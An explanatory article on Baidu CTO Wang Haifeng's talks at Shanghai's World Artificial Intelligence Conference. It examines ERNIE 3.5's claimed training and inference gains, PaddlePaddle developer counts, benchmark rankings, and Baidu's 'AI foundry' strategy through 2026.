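# Wang Haifeng's speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

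## Wang Haifeng, Baidu and the Shanghai conference

Wang Haifeng is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's best-known search engine. On 6 July 2023 he gave a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. He spoke about ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), Baidu's family of large language models, and PaddlePaddle (Feijiang), the software that Baidu and outside developers use to build and run such models. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, had made the technology famous the previous winter. Baidu had introduced a rival chatbot, ERNIE Bot, less than four months before Wang's speech.

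### Wang's career

Wang's background is in natural language processing, the part of computer science that tries to get machines to handle human language, for example by translating it, searching it or answering questions in it. He took all three of his degrees at the Harbin Institute of Technology and was chief research scientist at Toshiba's R&D Center before he joined Baidu in 2010, according to Baidu's biography of him, *Haifeng Wang*. He is a fellow and former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in the field, and the founding chair of its Asia-Pacific chapter. He also directs a national engineering research centre for deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers.

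In Shanghai, Wang Haifeng described Baidu technology that he had managed himself, having risen through both research and the core business. He became a vice president in 2013, oversaw the main search products from 2014 to 2017, became a senior vice president in 2018 and has been chief technology officer since May 2019. According to Wang Yuanlei (2026), in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, an article on Baidu's reorganisations for the research firm EqualOcean, Wang Haifeng helped set up Baidu's deep learning institute in 2013, put together its AI technology group in 2017, and from the end of 2018 ran both that group and the one responsible for basic technology. He then led the development of ERNIE Bot.

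Some of his themes predate the chatbot. In *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the World Intellectual Property Organization, he said that data and suitable uses matter most in getting AI from research to market. He also saw a trend towards combining hardware with software, and thought that pairing deep learning frameworks with AI chips could be an opening for "players aiming to dominate the future AI industry".

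Wang still appears to be chief technology officer in late 2026, though the job has shrunk. In November 2025 Baidu set up two departments that reported directly to Robin Li, its founder and chief executive: one for general-purpose models under Wu Tian and one for applied models under Jia Lei. Wang kept his title and still chaired the Technical Strategy Committee and headed Baidu Research, the technology site Pandaily reported in *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025). In May 2026 Baidu put a model committee above the two departments, also reporting to Li, and in July it brought in Sun Tianxiang, aged 29, to run the general-purpose department.

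Wang Yuanlei, writing in August 2026, lists the same three posts for Wang Haifeng and concludes that his span of control has clearly narrowed. Wang Yuanlei attributes this to Li's unhappiness with how little revenue the research spending had brought in. The new reporting lines are on record, but the motive is Wang Yuanlei's interpretation, partly supported by an unnamed industry insider, and deserves less weight.

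More people left in the autumn. On 29 October a Baidu public relations manager confirmed that Wu Tian, by then deputy head of Baidu Research, had left, as Ke Yang (2026) reported in *百度集团副总裁吴甜，已离职*. Two weeks later, Red Star Capital's *百度李彦宏最新判断* (2026), a news report on a speech by Li, cited press accounts that Liu Jing, who had led the later stages of training for the ERNIE models, had also left. Neither report lists Wang among those who left. The most recent source that states his posts dates from August 2026, and nothing in the later news contradicts it.

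### The conference

WAIC has met every year since 2018. It is part trade fair and part government occasion, and the list of hosts shows how much of the second there is. For the 2023 edition the organisers, in a briefing by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2023), named eight:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
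- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the Shanghai city government

A company that shows a new model in Shanghai thus shows it to the people who plan for its industry, and to the regulator with a say over what its chatbot may publish. The organisers wanted the event to be a weathervane for technology, a showcase for applications, an accelerator for industry and a council chamber for governance. (They gave governance a place in the conference's name in 2024.)

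The conference also attracts buyers. According to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), more than 800 companies showed over 3,000 products at the 2025 edition, including more than 100 making their global or Chinese debut. The conference's matchmaking service was to help more than 100 procurement groups with over 200 purchasing lists, and one of the four pavilions was largely for introducing start-ups to investors and customers. These are promotional figures from a state newspaper, and they describe a bigger event than the one Wang attended. But the conference had a commercial purpose from the start. *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC* (Lv, 2018) described the first one as a showcase for AI in transport, finance, retail, health care and manufacturing.

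The plans for 2023 reflected the industry's shift in attention from the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) to large models. A branch venue in Zhangjiang, a technology district of Shanghai, had chosen the metaverse and software developers as its themes, and Baidu was among the exhibitors of metaverse applications there. The venue's provisional timetable for 6 July also included forums on large models in driving and in medicine. A forum for developers was to fill all of 8 July, alongside a three-day job fair. Developers mattered particularly to Baidu because PaddlePaddle has little value unless other people use it.

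Li had spoken for the company at the conference in earlier years. He gave a keynote on 17 September 2018, the opening day of the first WAIC. He said AI would drive modernisation much as the spread of computing had done some 20 years before, and Lv reports that he urged companies to combine "AI thinking", "AI abilities" and "AI ethics". The last meant building security and ethical practice into everything a company did.

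Wang returned for the opening ceremony in 2020. The news site CnTechPost reported that he compared the state of AI to that of the internet in 2000, when it was easy to be confused and pessimistic and some companies would not survive. He divided the development of AI into technical, economic and social stages and put the present about halfway through the economic stage. On 8 July 2021 he told the conference that AI would influence society for the next 40 years and that its purpose was not to replace people, according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes at World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021).

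It is unclear who spoke for Baidu in 2019 and 2022, or whether Wang spoke on a smaller stage in any of those five years. Li's speeches, at least as the press reported them, were about the economy and society and hardly touched on how Baidu's systems work. A listener needed to know more about those systems to follow a speech by the chief technology officer.

### How a large model works

"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a neural network that has been trained on a very large amount of data and can do many different tasks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means using data to set those numbers.

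Most language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. For each parameter, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process with more text an enormous number of times. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

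That last point set large models apart from earlier ones. Gao Yang (2023), in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来*, a preview of the 2023 conference for a Shanghai newspaper, explains that the older "small models" learned from examples that people had labelled at great cost, and that a model made for one task was no use for another. This changed with a Google paper on self-attention, a mechanism by which a network learns which words in a sentence matter most for its meaning. Developers could then train models on huge quantities of unlabelled text from the web. People in the industry jokingly called this an aesthetics of violence, meaning that enough force could work miracles.

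Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much the same arithmetic on a far smaller set of selected examples. Training on questions paired with good answers turns a model that only continues text into one that responds to its user, and training on a bank's research reports can make a general model competent in finance. Baidu's hopes of selling to industry depended heavily on this step, because it let a factory or a hospital adapt an existing model instead of paying for a new one.

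Inference means using the finished model, whose parameters now stay fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again to produce the next, so in the simplest arrangement a 500-token answer takes 500 runs through the network. A company pays for training once per version but for inference every time someone asks a question. With millions of users, a model that runs twice as fast on the same machines is worth a lot of money.

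In the WIPO interview, Wang had named learning from few examples, while using little energy, as one of the biggest challenges for AI. Large models partly meet this challenge. Once trained, they can learn a new task from a handful of examples, but training them takes vast amounts of data and electricity.

Programmers use a deep learning framework to do most of this arithmetic. The programmer describes the network layer by layer, and the framework calculates how each parameter affects the penalty, divides the work among many chips and, after training, prepares the model to run quickly. Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, is open source, so anyone may use and change it. Its best-known American counterparts are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow.

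Baidu often presents all of this as a "full stack" of four layers: chips, framework, models and applications. When someone types a question into ERNIE Bot, the application sends it to an ERNIE model. PaddlePaddle, the framework, translates the model's operations into instructions for the chips, which do the calculations. Baidu's wording shifts a little over time. In AI Magazine's *TOP 10* (2026), a ranking of AI leaders in the Asia-Pacific region, Baidu calls the bottom layer "cloud infrastructure" and counts itself among the few companies in the world to offer all four layers.

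The engineering argument for owning every layer is reasonable. If the people who write the framework know which operations ERNIE uses most, and know the chips it runs on, they can make those operations faster. A company that buys its chips and uses someone else's framework has less room to do this, but it can switch when something better comes along and doesn't have to pay to keep four layers competitive at once. Only measurements can show whether the stack made ERNIE cheaper or better.

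### The "hundred-model war"

Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, ahead of the other big Chinese technology companies. Fortune reported that the debut cut Baidu's market value by $3 billion. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, began testing its Tongyi Qianwen model with business customers on 7 April, and the computer-vision company SenseTime presented its own family of models on 10 April. Fortune reported the next day that Beijing's state media had warned against "excessive hype" around AI. The speech-technology company iFlytek launched its Spark model on 6 May.

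By June China had 79 large models with a billion parameters or more, according to a survey that Gao cites. The press spoke of a "hundred-model war", a name taken from the "thousand-group war" among Chinese group-buying websites in the early days of the mobile internet. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime were all due to bring their models to Shanghai that July. The conference had already given its top prize in 2022 to a large model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei that worked with text, images and sound, but few people outside the field had noticed.

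It was hard to tell which company was ahead. Companies had usually compared parameter counts, but few people still found that measure convincing. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wanted models judged on a range of qualities, including speed, cost, energy efficiency and ease of use. Developers increasingly turned to exams. On the first day of that year's university entrance exams, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a model that it said had beaten ChatGPT on several Chinese tests, including questions from those same exams. Later in June, SenseTime announced that its chatbot was ahead of ChatGPT on three benchmarks. Both developers were presenting their own models' scores. By the time Wang spoke, it was nearly standard for a Chinese model to be presented as having overtaken ChatGPT on some test, so any such claim should be judged by which test was used and who ran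 it.

Gao treats the other contest, selling the models to industry, as the unsettled one. Li had predicted at a forum in Beijing that every industry would have its own large models. Baidu's competitors were already acting on a similar idea. The software company Transwarp planned to launch a model for financial analysts at the conference, and iFlytek had put a system into hospitals that drew up recovery plans for discharged patients. iFlytek also said that more than four million developer teams were using its open platform, so Baidu was not the only company trying to attract developers.

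## What Wang said in July 2023 and how the press reported it

Wang spoke on 6 July 2023, the first day of the sixth WAIC. Baidu does not appear to have published a transcript, so the available sources are short press reports. The most detailed one in English is Pandaily's *Baidu's CTO Wang Haifeng* (2023). The next morning, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao reported on a different part of the speech.

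Neither names the session. Xinmin Evening News, a local paper, reported on 7 July that the conference had one plenary on the frontiers of science and another on industrial development. Wang probably spoke at the industrial plenary, because Wenhui Bao puts his remarks next to those of Tang Daosheng, a senior executive at the internet company Tencent, on fitting large models to particular industries.

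### Wang's claims

Wang said PaddlePaddle now had 7.5 million developers, the first count Baidu had released that year. At the 2022 conference, Baidu had given 4.77 million as of that May, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *AI Open Source and Industrial Intelligence Summit Highlights China's AI Ecosystem Development* (2022), a summary of a Baidu post. The count grew 57% in about 14 months. Neither source defines a developer, so someone who registered once to try a tutorial may count as much as an engineer who uses the framework every day. Baidu gave eight million in both August and November, so this looks like a publicity figure that the company updates in round steps.

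Wang listed four changes in ERNIE 3.5, the latest version of the model behind ERNIE Bot: an upgraded base model, new fine-tuning techniques, "knowledge point" enhancement and better logical reasoning. He said the model's results had improved by 50%, training had become two or three times as fast (the reports conflict), and inference had become 30 times as fast.

Wang also talked about plugins, two of which Baidu had released on 17 June. Baidu Search, which was on by default, let the chatbot use current information, and ChatFile summarised long documents and answered questions about them. When the application detects that a question needs outside material, it sends a request to the search engine or file reader and adds the result to the text the model reads before answering. The model can then answer questions about events later than its training data and files it was not trained on, without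 any change to its parameters.

Wang promised more plugins from Baidu and others. Baidu was behind ChatGPT in this area. Wenhui Bao reported that Hou Yang, Microsoft's head for Greater China, told the same conference that ChatGPT would probably have more than 1,000 plugins by the formal launch of Microsoft's plugin system.

Wenhui Bao reported Wang's business proposal but left out his numbers. Companies need models for their own industries, he said, but making them is too expensive and difficult. Baidu therefore wanted to work like a chip foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. It would use its own computing power, data and very large models to produce custom models by a standard, automated process. Wang had already proposed this on 1 September 2022 at one of that year's smaller WAIC events, a summit organised by Baidu. According to Baidu Tech Salon, he said there that the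 industry would follow a pattern like that of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip foundry.

### What changed in the model

The July reports name the four changes but don't explain any of them. Wang gave more detail in a speech at Tsinghua University on 21 September. The news site Huanqiu covered the speech at length in *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* (2023).

As part of its work on the base model, Baidu adjusted the sources of the training text and the proportions among them, and improved how the model handles long texts. The proportions involve trade-offs. Huanqiu reported that, with the same number of parameters and amount of training data, a purely Chinese model is better at writing, while a multilingual one is better at understanding and logic.

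Wang gave the fine-tuning techniques long names, such as "multi-type, multi-stage supervised fine-tuning", but the basic methods are standard. That name presumably refers to several rounds of training on questions and good answers, with different kinds of examples each time. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the training program adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Baidu used reward models at several levels of detail, which might let it penalise one wrong step in an otherwise good answer.

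The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5* (2023) lists two more techniques from Baidu's June announcement. One was a mixture of loss functions, meaning that training used several kinds of penalty at once. The other was "double-flywheel model optimization", which was supposed to make the model improve steadily, though the name alone doesn't give enough detail to reproduce it.

With knowledge point enhancement, according to The Decoder, the system breaks a query into the pieces of knowledge it requires, looks for them in Baidu's knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and in search engines, and uses what it finds to write further prompts. For example, if a user asks how old the writer Lu Xun was when the last Qing emperor abdicated, the system needs Lu Xun's date of birth, September 1881, and the date of the abdication, February 1912. With both in the prompt, the model only has to work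 out that he was 30. If the search returns a wrong date, the model will probably get the age wrong.

China Daily's *Collection* (2023), a description of the technology published that November, places this technique at both the input and output stages but doesn't explain what it does at the output stage. An obvious use there would be checking a draft answer against the facts.

For logical reasoning, Baidu built special training data and combined neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. Huanqiu's account does little more than name the methods, and it includes no test of how much each one helped.

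### How the framework can speed up the model

uSMART's *百度(09888.HK):飛槳平台凝聚750萬名開發者 文心大模型3.5推理速度提升30倍*, a Hong Kong broker's digest of mainland reports, attributes all three of Wang's gains to joint tuning of PaddlePaddle and ERNIE. The clearest explanation of the speed gains is in a Baidu press release from August, which the trade site AIwire ran as *Baidu Unveils Major ERNIE Bot Expansion at Wave Summit 2023* (2023). Baidu credits "adaptive hybrid parallel training" for the faster training, and work on compression, inference and deployment for the faster answers.

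Parallel training can split the work among the chips in several ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to read. The groups have to combine their adjustments after every step.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Some stations stand idle while they wait for others.
- Model parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer, so the chips have to exchange results constantly.
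- Sharding spreads the stored parameters and the training program's working figures over a group of chips. This saves memory but adds traffic between them.

A hybrid scheme mixes these methods, and an adaptive one sets the mix according to the model and the machines. Baidu used all four to train ERNIE 3.0 on 384 Nvidia V100 chips, according to BestHub's *Knowledge‑Enhanced Semantic Understanding with Baidu ERNIE*. The possible gain depends on how long the chips sit idle. If they spent 70% of the time waiting, a split that cut this to 10% would triple the training speed on the same hardware.

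Inference can be sped up more, because the gains from several improvements multiply. Compression can store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the data the chips must fetch from memory. Better inference code can keep intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Deployment software can group questions from many users and run them together. If these steps made the system 2, 3 and 5 times as fast, it would be 30 times as fast overall. These factors are only illustrative, since Baidu's release doesn't give a breakdown.

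The release also uses a more precise word than the reports of the speech, giving increases in "throughput", the amount of work a system completes in a given time, where Pandaily has "speed". A server that handles 30 questions at once has a much higher throughput than one that takes them one at a time, but each user may wait just as long for an answer. Throughput determines Baidu's costs. Wang's figure doesn't mean that a reply that used to take 30 seconds now took one.

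### Two times or three, 17 or 30

Robin Li had given different numbers ten days earlier, on 26 June. He said that ERNIE 3.5 trained twice as fast as version 3.0 and that inference was 17 times faster, according to Li Dan (2023) in *Baidu Large AI Model Ernie 3.5 Training 2 Times Faster Than 3.0*, an article for the news site TMTPost.

The reports probably conflict on training speed because of translation. The magazine Xinmin Weekly quoted Wang using the phrase 提升2倍, "raised by two times". Strictly, this means three times the original speed, but many people use it loosely for doubling. Pandaily wrote "doubled". The August release gives a threefold increase, and in September Huanqiu used the phrase 达到原来的3倍, "reached three times the original", which is unambiguous. The inference figure stayed at about 30 from July to September, so Baidu was probably quoting the same measurements throughout,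 and the July training figure was more likely three than two. Li's "doubled" in June may have been the same mistake, although it also appears in The Decoder's account of Baidu's own announcement.

A translation error can't explain the difference between 17 and 30. Baidu may have deployed faster software between the two speeches, which is possible because compression and grouping don't require training a new model. Or it may have measured under different conditions, such as with more simultaneous users. None of the reports gives the type of chip, the length of the answers or the number of users. A further gain of 76% in ten days is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it without those details.

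The South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* reports that Li's baseline was the March test release of ERNIE Bot, which ran on ERNIE 3.0. The August release also uses March as the baseline, as do the figures Wang gave in November, when ERNIE 4.0 was already out. Liu Yang and Li Xuanmin (2023) report those figures in *百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化*.

| Date in 2023 | Speaker or document | Training speed | Inference speed | Source |
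|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Robin Li | doubled | 17 times | Li Dan |
| 6 July | Wang, Shanghai | 提升2倍 (two or three times) | 30 times | Xinmin Weekly |
| 17 August | Baidu press release | three times | over 30 times | AIwire |
| 21 September | Wang, Beijing | three times | over 30 times | Huanqiu |
| 9 November | Wang, Wuzhen | 3.6 times | over 50 times | Liu and Li |

Using March as the baseline made Baidu's gain look more impressive, because the first version of a service usually leaves plenty to optimise. The 30-fold gain shows how much Baidu improved on that version in four months, but not whether ERNIE was cheaper to run than ChatGPT or Alibaba's model.

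A training run that took 30 days in March would take 15 at double speed and 10 at triple. If a thousand answers cost 100 yuan to produce in March, they would cost about 5.90 yuan at 17 times the throughput and 3.30 yuan at 30 times, assuming the same hardware was equally busy. Most of the saving had come by the time Li spoke, but going from 17 to 30 times would still cut the remaining cost by 43%.

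### "Results up 50%"

The 50% figure is the weakest of the three numbers. The Chinese is 模型效果提升50%, where 效果 means roughly "effect" or "results", and no report names a test for it. The South China Morning Post reported that Li had used the same figure in June for the "cumulative improvement in model performance".

"50% better" could mean several things. If the old model answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly, the new one would get 90 if correct answers rose by half, or 80 if mistakes fell by half. Baidu might instead have averaged several internal scores or asked people to rate the answers. The August release has more such figures, including an 8.3-fold expansion in "knowledge scope" and a 2.1-fold increase in "chain-of-thought" (reasoning written out in steps), again with no unit.

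Xinmin Weekly gives a more specific result on the same page as Wang's 50%. It reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's new language model had raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.9 to 73.2. That gain sounds smaller, but other researchers can run the same test.

Baidu did cite outside evaluations of ERNIE. The best documented is one by the state newspaper China Science Daily, which Baidu publicised on 27 June. Reuters' *Baidu's Ernie 3.5 beats ChatGPT on some metrics* quotes the company's claim that ERNIE 3.5 beat ChatGPT "in comprehensive ability scores" and the stronger GPT-4 "in several Chinese capabilities". The newspaper used three existing sets of exam questions and gave the models a few examples before each question, according to Coinspeaker's *Baidu Says Ernie 3.5 Outdid ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Key Metrics*. The results were mixed, as IBTimes UK's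 *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* (2023) shows:

- AGIEval, which Microsoft researchers built from standardised exams for people, has Chinese and English parts. In English, ERNIE 3.5 beat ChatGPT but not GPT-4.
- C-Eval has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. ERNIE 3.5 beat both.
- MMLU, from a group of American universities, covers the sciences and humanities. ERNIE 3.5 failed to beat both, and the wording leaves open whether it lost to one or to the two of them.

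Baidu's claim was therefore fairly accurate as worded, since it covered only Chinese. But success in multiple-choice exams is only loosely related to how well a chatbot writes a report or answers a customer. Exam questions also circulate online, so the training data for any of these models may have included some of them.

In an earlier evaluation, a research centre under Xinhua, the state news agency, asked the models 300 questions covering 36 abilities in four categories: basic abilities, IQ, EQ and work efficiency. Chen reports in *Chinese tech giant Baidu's Ernie Bot tops the ranking* that ERNIE Bot came first among the Chinese models in all four and second to GPT-4 in IQ. With about eight questions per ability, a single answer could change a score noticeably. The ranking was out by 12 June, two weeks before Li announced version 3.5, so the evaluation may have tested an older model.

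At Tsinghua, Wang's evidence included a ranking by the market research firm IDC. Huanqiu reported that ERNIE 3.5 came first overall and received full marks on seven of the 12 measures. It also came first for algorithms and industry coverage, so part of the ranking reflects Baidu's reach as a supplier. A team at Tsinghua's journalism school compared seven models on 20 measures and put ERNIE Bot above ChatGPT, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First*. These rankings are decent evidence that ERNIE was among the best Chinese models in the summer of 2023, but Baidu chose which ones to publicise, and none of them supports the 50% figure.

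### The press reports

Pandaily and uSMART both mention the 7.5 million developers in their headlines, and uSMART's also mentions the 30-fold gain in inference. Both outlets describe PaddlePaddle as supporting model production "upwards" and adapting to hardware "downwards". Pandaily and Xinmin Weekly list the same four changes to ERNIE in the same order, followed by the same three numbers. All three outlets introduce Wang with the same two job titles.

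The three reports share so many details that they probably draw on a Baidu text rather than the reporters' own notes. In the company's June statement, Wang had already spoken of "broad enhancements in efficacy, functionality, and performance", and Pandaily's report of the July speech uses almost the same three terms. The 50%, twofold and 30-fold figures also appear together in Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu Wenxin Large Model Leads AI Evaluation with 7 Full Scores*, a summary of a post from one of Baidu's own channels. So for the numbers, the three reports amount to a single source, Baidu. Wenhui Bao's report looks more independent because it includes a foundry comparison and gives no speed figures.

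None of the four questioned what Wang said. Pandaily quoted Li's June remarks on the safety of version 3.5 but left out his figure of 17, so its readers couldn't see that the number had changed. Xinmin Weekly came closest to expressing doubt when its reporter, after several pages of new models and percentages, asked whether readers were feeling dizzy and admitted to feeling dizzy too. The Decoder had been more cautious in June, when it put "claims" in its headline.

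Wang was also a minor figure in the day's news. Xinmin Weekly gave him one sentence, and several paragraphs to SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wenhui Bao gave him a short paragraph in a long article that had more on Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and on Huawei's rotating chairman, Hu Houkun. *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (Wang Ke, 2023), in the China Securities Journal, quoted Hu and Elon Musk, who predicted that robots would outnumber people, but didn't mention Wang Haifeng. Xinmin Evening News didn't mention him either in its two-page spread, where Baidu appears only as co-author, with Tongji University, of a white paper on the law of self-driving cars.

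## Industrial use and Baidu's strategy from 2023 to 2026

Wang had argued since 2019 that companies could now produce AI much as industry produces goods, and his comparison with a chip foundry came out of that argument. Baidu has built its business strategy around a similar idea, which can be partly tested against its accounts for 2025 and 2026.

### AI as an industrial product

Wang gave a full version of the argument at Tsinghua in September 2023. According to Huanqiu, he called deep learning general, because it works on many different problems, and said that deep learning platforms had the features of large-scale industry:

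- Standardisation: the framework works with many makes of chip, and Baidu tunes its models and framework together, so developers don't have to start afresh for every machine.
- Automation: software takes over much of the work between training a model and putting it into service.
- Modularity: developers start from a library of ready-made models.

For example, a factory that wants to find scratches on metal parts could take an image model from the library, fine-tune it on photographs of its own parts, and use the software to compress it to fit a small computer beside the production line. Without such tools, the factory would need a research team to build the system.

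Large models extend the argument because one model can now do jobs that used to need several. Wang gave parsing, translation and question answering as examples at the Zhiyuan AI conference in Beijing on 14 June 2024. He also compared AI to the mechanical, electrical and information revolutions, each of which he associated with standardised, automated and modular production, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*.

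The argument is strongest on cost, because training a large model costs the same whether one company uses it or ten thousand do, so sharing it makes sense. The foundry comparison is weaker, because TSMC's customers can't easily build a chip plant, but a company that wants a language model can download one with public parameters and run it on rented machines. The comparison also covers only how the model is made. A bank still has to connect the model to its records, check the answers and change how its staff work, and much of that differs between banks.

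In Wuzhen in November 2023, Wang said that ERNIE had already proved the approach. Huanqiu reported that Baidu and its partners had built more than ten industry models in fields such as energy, finance, aerospace and film. These projects show that some large organisations were willing to try the idea, but not that Baidu could produce custom models cheaply and in large numbers, as a foundry would.

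Baidu had an obvious interest in the argument. It gives PaddlePaddle away and earns money by renting out computing power, charging for access to models through its Qianfan cloud platform, and selling applications. A company that takes Wang's advice and doesn't train its own large model may pay Baidu for any of these. In August 2026 Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, told analysts that the full stack and its own chips also lowered Baidu's costs, according to ITHome's record of the earnings call, *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026).

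By then, Shen's list of the stack's layers had cloud infrastructure where Wang's 2023 list had the framework, so PaddlePaddle no longer had a layer of its own.

### Robin Li at WAIC in 2024

On 4 July 2024 Li spoke for Baidu at the conference's main forum on industrial development. He told developers to compete over applications, saying that a foundation model (a general model that others build on) was worthless without them. Wenhui Bao reported that he gave the "hundred-model war" some credit for helping China catch up, but said it had wasted enormous resources, especially computing power.

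His main example was a courier company that used ERNIE to process orders. Customers could send a parcel with one picture or one sentence instead of going through a series of steps, which cut the average time per order from over three minutes to 19 seconds. The model also handled more than 90% of after-sales problems. This is a small, useful application, though customers presumably get much of the time saved because they no longer fill in a form. The 90% figure matters more to the company's costs, but it would be more informative if Li had said how many of those customers were satisfied.

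Li also warned against a "super app trap", the belief that an AI product needs a billion daily users to succeed. He preferred "super capable" applications that do valuable work in particular industries. According to *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024), he was most hopeful about agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, and expected more than a million of them in fields from health care to farming.

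Others at the forum disagreed with parts of this. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, wanted models to become more like people and thought it was a mistake to treat them merely as better tools. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was closer to Li's view and said applications were not yet good enough for existing models.

Li's advice suited Baidu, which had entered the model race early and would gain some customers if other firms stopped training their own models. He also argued for closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. He said an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Whether that is true depends on how good the best open model is at the time. Baidu did not hold to this position, and released its ERNIE 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

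### Wang's speeches in June 2024

There appear to be no press reports of Wang speaking at WAIC in 2024, 2025 or 2026. He spoke in Shanghai on 12 November 2024, but at Baidu World, the company's own conference. Two speeches he gave in Beijing the month before Li's speech are the best guide to his views around that time.

At the Zhiyuan conference, Wang was more enthusiastic about models than Li was three weeks later. He thought language models still had plenty of room to improve, and he expected the scaling law to hold for several more years. Under this law, models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The two men's views were compatible, since Li objected to many companies duplicating the same work, while Wang was discussing what further work could achieve.

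Wang also said that inference was now about 105 times as fast as at ERNIE's first release, up from the 30 times he had given in Shanghai, and that training efficiency had risen 5.1-fold. If Baidu was still measuring inference speed by throughput, answers that cost 100 yuan to produce in March 2023 would now cost about 0.95 yuan on the same hardware.

In late June, at its Wave Summit developer conference, Baidu introduced ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, a faster version of the model it had released the previous October. Wang said that ERNIE Bot had gained 300 million users and that ERNIE handled 500 million queries a day.

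### Digital presenters and "daily active agents"

At WAIC in 2025, Baidu promoted digital presenters, computer-generated hosts that can sell goods in live video. A language model generates their words, and other models generate the voice, face and gestures. They fit Wang's industrial argument well because a shop can adapt a ready-made presenter instead of hiring a host for every hour on air.

Baidu reports its income from presenters under "AI-native marketing services", which also includes agents for advertisers. In the third quarter of 2025, the category's revenue was up 262% year on year. A year later it was down 15%, according to Zhongguo Shangbao's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Baidu doesn't give a figure for presenters alone, so they may have done better or worse than the category.

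The 2026 message was about "daily active agents", a measure Li had proposed in Beijing on 13 May to replace the daily active users that internet companies count. He argued that tokens, the units in which companies buy model output, measure cost rather than value, and predicted that daily active agents would eventually exceed 10 billion worldwide, according to TechNode (2026).

At WAIC on 17 July, the market research firm IDC published a report on the measure. Wallstreetcn's *From Token to DAA* (2026) gives IDC's forecast as 28.6 million active agents in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030. On average, the number would more than double each year from 2026 to 2030.

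Li's point about tokens is reasonable, because a badly designed agent may use ten times as many as a good one to do the same job. But agents are harder to count than tokens. A company could take one program that reads, checks and pays invoices, split it into three agents, and triple its score without getting any more work done. TMTPost's *WAIC 2026* (2026) described the proposal as part of a contest among companies at the conference to define what counts as progress.

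Baidu also showed Famou 2.0, an agent for problems such as production scheduling and logistics. Factories, ports and energy companies use it to search for the best plan under many constraints. In a later example, from a sponsored article on Caixin's website, four robot arms cut the same workpiece. Famou estimates how long each operation will take, divides the cutting among the arms and checks that they won't collide.

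Li Annan, who heads the product, told Wallstreetcn that large customers mostly run Famou on their own systems, in projects that typically last about three years. Medium-sized companies, with annual output of one to ten billion yuan, are better suited to a cheaper cloud subscription. The subscriptions are much closer to Wang's idea of standardised production than the three-year projects, which seem more like traditional consulting.

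### Developers and users

Baidu's developer count tripled between July 2023 and September 2025, but Baidu changed its description of who it was counting. The 2025 figure comes from a headline on the technology site DoNews, and the June 2024 figure comes from China Daily.

| Date | Developers | Label | Organisations served | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7.5 million | PaddlePaddle | not given | Pandaily |
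| September 2023 | 8 million | PaddlePaddle ecosystem | 220,000 | Huanqiu |
| November 2023 | 8 million | PaddlePaddle plus ERNIE ecosystem | 220,000 | Huanqiu |
| June 2024 | 14.65 million | PaddlePaddle AI ecosystem | 370,000 | China Daily |
| November 2024 | 18.08 million | PaddlePaddle-ERNIE | 430,000 | Huanqiu |
| September 2025 | 23.33 million | PaddlePaddle-ERNIE ecosystem | 760,000 | DoNews |

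The new label didn't raise the count at once, since Baidu gave eight million both before and after adding ERNIE. The rapid growth came from September 2023 to November 2024, when the number of developers rose 126%, while the number of models they had created rose only 26%, from 800,000 to 1.01 million. Many of the new developers were probably using ERNIE through Baidu's cloud and never built a neural network with PaddlePaddle. If so, they are still useful business for Baidu, but the 23.33 million figure is not a count of people who use the framework.

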